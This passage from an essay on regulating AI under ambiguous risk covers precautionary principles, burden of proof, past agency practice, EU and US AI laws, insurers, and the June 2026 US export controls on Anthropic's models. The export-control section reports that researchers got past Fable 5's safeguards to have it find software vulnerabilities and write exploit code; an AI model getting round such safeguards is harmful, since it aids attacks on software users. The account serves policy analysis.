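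When wrongly permitting an AI system has a much higher expected loss than wrongly blocking it, or the reverse, hardly any test result could change the decision. Kaivanto thinks the regulator should then block or permit the system at once, which he compares to a red or green light. He compares the cases in between to an amber light, where the regulator waits and monitors, for example in a regulatory sandbox that limits how much harm a mistake can do.

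Weaker tests narrow the amber range. Suppose the average scores of dangerous and safe systems differ by only a fifth of a standard deviation. With the cut-off in Kaivanto's illustrations, the light turns red once a missed harm has about 1.75 times the expected cost of a false alarm. If the averages differ by a full standard deviation, the light doesn't turn red until the ratio reaches about 23. If people trust no test, the amber range disappears, and small disagreements about costs can lead one group to demand a ban and another to demand no rules.

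Under the framework, officials considering a specific measure must state how bad each mistake would be, but this doesn't resolve the ambiguity, since the regulator still has to choose between 0.1% and 2%. Kaivanto also thinks sandboxes can work for particular uses of AI but not for the general-purpose models behind them. It's hard to limit the harm from a mistake when one model serves thousands of purposes.

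### Regulate, hold back or prepare

Tokson asks what an agency should do if its scientists report that a new technology could cause enormous harm but can't quantify the risk. It seems absurd to do nothing until they can. He concludes that AI calls for meaningful regulation now, and he rejects even a flexible wait-and-see policy. The example supports the weak precautionary principle, but it isn't enough to support his conclusion about AI. He accepts that regulation would be unjustified if the uncertain losses to innovation probably outweighed the uncertain harms it prevented.

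Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, makes the case for less regulation. He argues that new technologies repeatedly cause wonder, then fear, then hasty laws, and traces the pattern from the printing press to ChatGPT. In his view, lawmakers can't know enough to regulate a fast-changing technology well, large companies shape the rules to suit themselves, and agencies find outdated rules hard to replace. He adds that courts can meanwhile apply existing law on fraud, negligence and contracts to AI.

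Many past fears were exaggerated, but those about asbestos and leaded petrol were justified. A bigger difficulty for the case against precaution is that courts mostly act after the harm, and they could not act at all after human extinction. A company also can't lose more than it owns. If it has assets worth 100 units and its system has a 1.05% chance of doing 1,500 units of damage, the expected damage is 15.75 units, but the company can expect to pay only 1.05.

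Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, also emphasizes redress after harm, along with insurance. She argues that risk management can't prevent harms nobody can foresee, and that some harm is inevitable as society learns about generative AI. This is a good objection to long checklists of known dangers, but a weaker one to limiting the number of users, which can reduce the damage even from a failure nobody imagined.

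Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare for it. They recommend that companies report on their most advanced models, that the law protect employees who reveal dangers, and that agencies hire experts and learn to test AI systems. They also favour if-then rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs. They estimate that one proposed American reporting rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

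Some argue that governments should spend almost without limit on preparing for the transition to very powerful AI, because even a 5% chance of improving it would justify the expense. Many calls for precaution rely on similar reasoning about small chances and enormous stakes. The reasoning is more persuasive here because the money that might be wasted is mostly public, so such measures come close to satisfying Rawls's condition that little is lost by being careful.

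An if-then rule protects people only if officials can detect its trigger before the harm occurs. A poorly chosen trigger can also become obsolete. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock therefore want agencies to be able to update definitions. They also accept that strict regulation may become necessary if severe dangers appear.

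### Who should have to prove what

When evidence is scarce, the burden of proof can decide the case against whoever bears it. If a company must show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of catastrophe is below the break-even point of 1.32%, it would need about 227 comparable releases without a catastrophe, which it can't make without permission. If the regulator must instead show that the chance is above 1.32%, the only convincing evidence might be a catastrophe.

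Who must produce the evidence and who wins if it is inconclusive are separate questions. The company developing an AI system knows it best and can usually test it most cheaply, so it makes sense to require the company to produce the evidence. The European Commission notes that the law already does this for medicines, pesticides and food additives, which companies can't sell until they have done the scientific work. The Commission rejects a general rule reversing the burden of proof and prefers to decide case by case. Regulators would also have to check the company's tests, since it has an interest in the results.

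The stakes can then determine how strong the evidence has to be. With a break-even point of 1.32%, the regulator should prefer release to refusal when it is at least 98.7% sure that no catastrophe will follow. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, it would need to be about 99.9% sure. Kaivanto points out that under the super-strong principle it would need to be 100% sure, which is more than American criminal courts require to convict someone. Experts who disagree about the probability of catastrophe can still agree on a standard based on the stakes, though they will disagree about whether a company has met it.

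Some people would settle doubtful cases in favour of the status quo, partly because its odds are often better known. For example, a hospital that has worked without an AI system for decades has a fair idea of how many diagnoses its doctors miss. Another reason is that the people a new system would endanger may never have agreed to the risk.

Sunstein recalls Keynes's warning that people who know little about the future tend to assume it will resemble the present. Someone who thinks refusing an AI system is safe because life without it has been tolerable may be making this mistake. Winter and Bullock may be making it too, since they favour innovation partly because new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. The hospital's records are good evidence about diagnosis without AI, but they can't show what would happen if one country halted AI development while others continued.

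## What AI rules and regulators have done

Regulators rarely write down how much they trust an estimate, so researchers have to infer their attitude to ambiguity from their decisions. Economists have done this since the 1980s for American agencies that deal with toxic waste and medicines. Those agencies have made hundreds of comparable decisions, whereas AI regulators have made only a few.

### Toxic waste

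When a health risk is uncertain, agencies usually choose assumptions that give high estimates, as Nichols and Zeckhauser explained in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986). If one set of assumptions implied 1 cancer per 100,000 people and another implied 1 per 10,000, most agencies would use the second, even if it were much less likely to be accurate. This is close to applying the maxmin rule to the hazard.

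If the lower figure has a 90% chance of being right, the average risk is 1.9 per 100,000, but the agency acts as if it were 10. It will put more effort into this chemical than into one with a well-established risk of 4 per 100,000, even though the second will probably cause four times as many cancers. The exaggeration grows when an agency multiplies several cautious figures. Suppose a risk is the product of three independent quantities with equally wide, bell-shaped uncertainty on a logarithmic scale. If the agency gives each quantity a value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding, the true risk has about a 0.2% chance of exceeding the result.

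The practice that Nichols and Zeckhauser describe uses pessimistic figures only for the hazard. An agency that disliked ambiguity itself would also use them for the damage its own rules might do. The practice could equally come from a policy of putting health first, or from wanting to avoid "unpleasant surprises" for which people would blame the agency.

Viscusi and Hamilton, in *Are Risk Regulators Rational?* (1999), examined decisions at 130 sites in Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up abandoned hazardous waste. Political variables and biases in risk perception largely explained how much risk regulators would leave in place. Regulators also treated risks to possible future residents near a site the same way as risks to current ones. Politics affected how much they spent per cancer avoided, especially at the least efficient sites. None of these patterns is an attitude to unknown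 odds, so strictness alone does not show that a regulator is averse to ambiguity.

A second Superfund study, by Gupta, Van Houtven and Cropper, comes a little closer to showing ambiguity aversion. It found that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) preferred burning contaminated soil to sealing it in place, and at larger sites seemed willing to pay up to $40 million more to do so. This could be ambiguity aversion, because nobody knows exactly how likely a sealed site is to leak in fifty years. But Congress had told the agency in 1986 to favour permanent treatment, and an agency that expected the seals to fail would have made the same choice. The EPA also considered cost, which a regulator looking only at the worst case for health would not do.

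A better test would use the same kind of data to compare sites that have the same central estimate of people's exposure but different high-end estimates. The EPA's site assessments often give both. If the agency cleans up more thoroughly where the gap between the estimates is wider, and neither politics nor the law explains the difference, then ambiguity probably affects its decisions.

Even this comparison would have to account for how rare the harm is. *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks* points out that small probabilities are often poorly known because measuring them precisely takes large samples. Estimating a 50% chance to within a fifth of its value takes about 96 observations, while estimating a 1% chance equally well takes about 9,500. Ambiguous dangers therefore tend to be rare, and people in laboratory experiments gave rare losses too much weight even when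 they showed hardly any aversion to ambiguity.

### Medicines

Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) argue in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is strongly averse to ambiguous risks but should prefer them to well-known risks of the same average size, because an ambiguous risk offers a chance to learn.

Suppose a year's use of a medicine brings 8 units of benefit and 10 units of harm. If the regulator is sure of the harm, it should refuse the medicine, because approval would lose 2 units a year. Now suppose the harm is equally likely to be 0 or 20, and a year's use will show which. Approval still loses 2 units on average in the first year. In the second year, the regulator keeps the medicine only if it is harmless, which gains ½ × 8 = 4 units on average. Over two years, approval therefore gains 2 units on average.

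In *Ambiguity, learning opportunities and risk-neutral regulation*, the economist Alan Randall disputes part of this. He agrees that a chance to learn can justify riskier decisions, but finds no reason for regulators to seek out ambiguity. The gain in the example comes entirely from what is learned in the first year, and without that learning the two medicines would be equally bad. Randall adds that the effect shrinks as penalties grow. In the example, it vanishes if discovering that the medicine is harmful also means a further loss of more than 4 units, such as permanent injuries.

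The FDA's caution might also come from fear of blame, which Viscusi and Zeckhauser cite. Journalists can find patients injured by an approved drug, but seldom those who died because a drug was not yet available. The AIDS epidemic made those deaths easier to see. From the late 1980s activists publicly accused the FDA of letting people die waiting for drugs, and in 1992 the agency introduced accelerated approval, which allows some drugs onto the market with less evidence. The odds of side effects were no better known than before, so the change fits fear of blame better than ambiguity aversion. But dying patients also had more to gain from an untested drug, which could explain the change instead.

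### What triggers a duty in AI law

The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, but few of its duties depend on calculating that combination. The Act bans a short list of practices, including some kinds of social scoring, and only a few of the bans mention likelihood. The ban on manipulative systems, for example, applies when significant harm has happened or is "reasonably likely". The Act also lists high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and companies must meet safety requirements before selling systems for those uses. A company can avoid these requirements by documenting that its system poses no significant risk, for example because the system does only a narrow clerical task.

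The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The company can argue that its model is an exception, but must supply the evidence. Unless it succeeds, it must test the model, assess and reduce the dangers, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a company that refuses.

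The code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 to help companies comply comes closest to allowing for ambiguity. Companies that sign it decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and add a safety margin for the weaknesses of their assessments. Two models with the same test results could then face different limits because one set of tests was less reliable. However, a regulator who is neutral towards ambiguity may also want a larger margin when measurements are poor, if missing a danger is much worse than raising a false alarm.

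The Act also requires EU countries to provide regulatory sandboxes. Each test in a sandbox runs for a limited time, and the authorities can stop it if they find a significant danger that nobody can reduce. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith avoids administrative fines but still has to pay for any damage it causes. Unlike the sandbox in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the Act's is optional for companies and doesn't limit what they develop outside it.

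California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets numerical thresholds for the severity of a catastrophic risk but not for its likelihood. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also happen in one of several listed ways, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Because the law gives no figure for "material", a court could decide that the word covers both estimates from the regulator's two experts, 0.1% and 2%, or only the 2%.

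The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred companies from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, doesn't include the ban. Technology companies had lobbied against the bill, and the changes also brought it closer to California's law, so the removal is weak evidence of how legislators saw the danger. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028.

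| Rule | What brings a company or system under it | How likelihood enters | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | A list of uses | The company assesses it | Sets conditions for sale |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Over 10²⁵ calculations in training, or the Commission's decision | The company assesses it | Requires testing, mitigation and reports, and allows restrictions |
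| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ calculations, and for the heavier duties over $500 million in yearly revenue | "Foreseeable and material" | Requires published safety plans and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of the most advanced models | Wording close to California's | Requires published safety plans and incident reports within 72 hours |

Legislators set thresholds for computing power and revenue because inspectors can check them, not because a model becomes dangerous at exactly 10²⁶ calculations. The thresholds let a government act without agreeing on a probability, which is a sensible response to ambiguity whether or not people dislike it.

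An ambiguity-averse legislature would write a different kind of rule, with duties that became stricter as credible estimates of a risk spread further apart, even if their average stayed the same. For example, it might require a staged release whenever independent estimates of the chance of catastrophe differed by more than a factor of ten. The European, Californian and New York laws contain no such clause. The American laws mostly require information, which is useful to any regulator whose decision it might change, whether or not that regulator is averse to ambiguity.

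### The export controls of June 2026

The US government went much further in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own staff, access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

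Lutnick wrote that officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds for the controls. One is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other applies when there is an "unacceptable risk" of an item being diverted to foreign military intelligence. Neither requires officials to give a probability. The law firm adds that the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and had long advised companies that remote access to software was not an export.

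A report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards, prompted the order. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models and found that weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. The company had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test. If the finding is correct, Chinese intelligence would have gained little from the reported technique even without the order. Officials may instead have worried that a narrow bypass was a sign of a much broader one that nobody had found yet.

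That worry involves unknown odds, but an official with no aversion to ambiguity could share it. Suppose the official thinks there is a 95% chance that the safeguards are strong and a 5% chance that they are weak. The chance of serious misuse is 0.5% if they are strong and 10% if they are weak, so the overall chance is 0.98%. If a narrow bypass is three times as likely to turn up when safeguards are weak, the report raises the probability of weak safeguards to 13.6% and the overall chance of misuse to 1.8%. An official whose break-even point lay between 0.98% and 1.8% would permit the model on 9 June and stop it on 12 June using ordinary probabilities.

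The timing also counts against a strict worst-case rule. Reuters, citing a person close to Anthropic, reports that the government tested Fable before its release and approved it. An official who used maxmin and already took the 10% seriously would have rejected the model at that point. The order fits maxmin only if officials had dismissed the possibility of weak safeguards until the Amazon report made them reconsider.

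The government then restored access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a group of trusted partners to use Mythos again. He had evaluated "diversion risks" and decided that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first, for organizations that defend critical infrastructure, while Fable stayed off for several more days. This order suggests that officials cared more about who used the model than about how well anyone understood it. Ambiguity aversion may still have played a part, since officials who have vetted a user know more about how likely that user is to misuse the model.

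On 30 June Lutnick lifted the remaining controls, and Fable returned the next day. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on rules for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic had also trained a new filter to block the technique in the Amazon report. By the end of June the government had more evidence, the product was safer and the company was more cooperative. Any of these could have changed the government's decision, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) noted that it wasn't clear which had.

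Several things about the first decision remain unclear. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), sent on 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick for the factual basis of the "unacceptable risk", the tests behind it, and the standard of evidence. They also asked whether the department had applied the same standard to other companies' models.

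Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, gave a partial answer at a hearing that S&P Global (2026) covered in July. He testified that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also part of the Commerce Department, handles such assessments. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, had not formally reviewed the order, and Kessler said the law did not require them to.

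### The framework for access before release

Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of how good they are at cyber operations.

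The trigger is therefore a model's capability, so no one has to estimate how likely the model is to be misused. On paper the framework only gathers information, because the order rules out any mandatory licence, but companies may see it differently after June. Kessler told the House hearing that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the voluntary route. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a wider launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps amount to licensing, though it accepts that another administration might have taken similar action against Mythos.

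The agencies finished the framework around the start of August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the campaign group Protect Democracy explains why it sued for the framework's text, its legal authority and the names of the companies involved. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that all 30 relevant records (60 pages) were exempt from disclosure. The records include a seven-page framework dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that outsiders still don't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

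We can learn more about what influenced the order from earlier drafts than from the hidden text. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed signing a nearly identical version in late May. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, the draft gave the government up to 90 days of access, some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed order allows up to 30. A regulator who disliked unknown odds would not normally give up two-thirds of the testing time unless the delay also had serious drawbacks. For companies the drawback would be lost sales, and officials may have been thinking of competition with China.

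### What insurers have done

Insurers also lack agreed probabilities for AI risks, but they don't have to worry about voters. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to sell policies that exclude liabilities from AI. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to any actual or alleged use of AI, while AIG had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Since January 2026 Verisk, a company that writes standard policy terms, has offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI.

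An exclusion may reflect ambiguity aversion, but insurers also have good reason to avoid risks that could produce many claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim. Its expected payout is $100 million, and if the claims are unrelated, the total will almost always fall between $80 million and $120 million. If the firms all use the same AI model, and any failure would hit all of them at once, the insurer instead has a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. An insurer with $5 billion in capital would have to turn down the second group even if it knew that the probability was exactly 1%. An executive at the insurance broker Aon made a similar point to the *Financial Times*, saying that the industry could handle a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company but not an AI mistake that caused thousands of losses together.

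Other insurers are selling cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 some insurers at Lloyd's of London began to cover losses from faulty chatbots through a start-up called Armilla. Armilla first measures how well a system works, and the policy pays if the system later performs worse. Testing turns some of the ambiguity into risk, which makes the cover easier to price, whatever the insurer's attitude to ambiguity.

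Prices could show whether insurers are averse to ambiguity. An insurer that fears only simultaneous claims should be willing to cover a single small firm for little more than the expected loss. It should also be willing to cover many firms if the government pays for losses above some limit, as the US government does for terrorism. An ambiguity-averse insurer would want a large extra margin in both cases. If the margin remained even where every firm had to buy cover, it could not be due merely to the insurer's fear of attracting the riskiest customers.

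An insurance exclusion also differs from a regulator's refusal because the firm can still use the AI system. The firm has to cover any excluded loss itself, and if it can't pay, its victims bear the loss.

### Telling the explanations apart

Officials who restrict an AI system may think harm is likely, or unlikely but terrible. They may also be averse to ambiguity, afraid of blame, worried about a rival country, or responding to pressure from companies. In Anthropic's case, some critics also suspect revenge. These motives lead to different behaviour in some situations.

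| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Harm seems likely | Officials record a high best estimate, and keep the restriction when research confirms it |
| Harm seems unlikely but terrible | They record a low estimate, and still keep the restriction when research confirms it |
| Ambiguity aversion | They lift the restriction when research confirms the estimate without lowering it, and are just as wary of unknown dangers from withholding a system |
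| Fear of blame | They become more permissive when another body takes responsibility, or when the victims of delay become visible |
| Security rivalry | They restrict by nationality, and relent when the rival has an equally capable model |
| Industry pressure | They change a rule after companies ask, with no new evidence about the danger |
| Revenge | They treat companies with equally capable models differently, depending on past quarrels |

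Security rivalry is the explanation that best fits the June decisions. It was the stated reason, the order restricted foreigners, and trusted American organizations regained access first. It fits less well with the order's application to people of every foreign nationality, including those of American allies, and with Anthropic's report that a Chinese model already had the abilities in question. Officials may have made the order broad because users can pass on what they get from a model, or because officials had little time.

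There is less evidence that officials thought harm was likely. According to Sobhan, the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, compared the most advanced models' capabilities to nuclear weapons. That comparison is about how much damage the models could do, so he could have made it even if he thought a disaster was unlikely.

Revenge is hard to rule out as a motive for the government's order against Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. In Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, one commentator suspects that officials weren't seriously frightened by the model. The limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 count somewhat against revenge, because the government had no such quarrel with OpenAI. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while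 Anthropic received an order after its own, with threats of criminal penalties.

Companies may have pressed the government both for and against the controls. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift them, while *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the order. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this report, and told the House hearing that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". Amazon sells its own AI models but is also a major investor in Anthropic, so its commercial interest in the outcome is unclear.

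Nobody has published direct evidence on whether fear of blame influenced officials. They had approved Fable days earlier, and would have looked careless if a foreign service had used the bypass that Amazon had reported to them. Secrecy makes the motive harder to test, because the public can't blame officials for misapplying a standard it has never seen. A change in strictness after Congress or an independent panel took over the final decision would suggest that fear of blame had played a part.

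The June case would offer one good test of ambiguity aversion if CAISI's assessments of the old safeguards, from before and after those weeks of testing, became public. Anthropic reports that CAISI examined both the old safeguards and the new ones. If the estimated chance of misuse fell sharply, the government had at first overestimated the chance of harm. If the estimate stayed the same but its range narrowed, and officials would then have accepted Fable's return with its old filter, the width of the range had worried them. If they would still have insisted on the new filter, they wanted a lower chance of misuse, regardless of how precisely they knew it.
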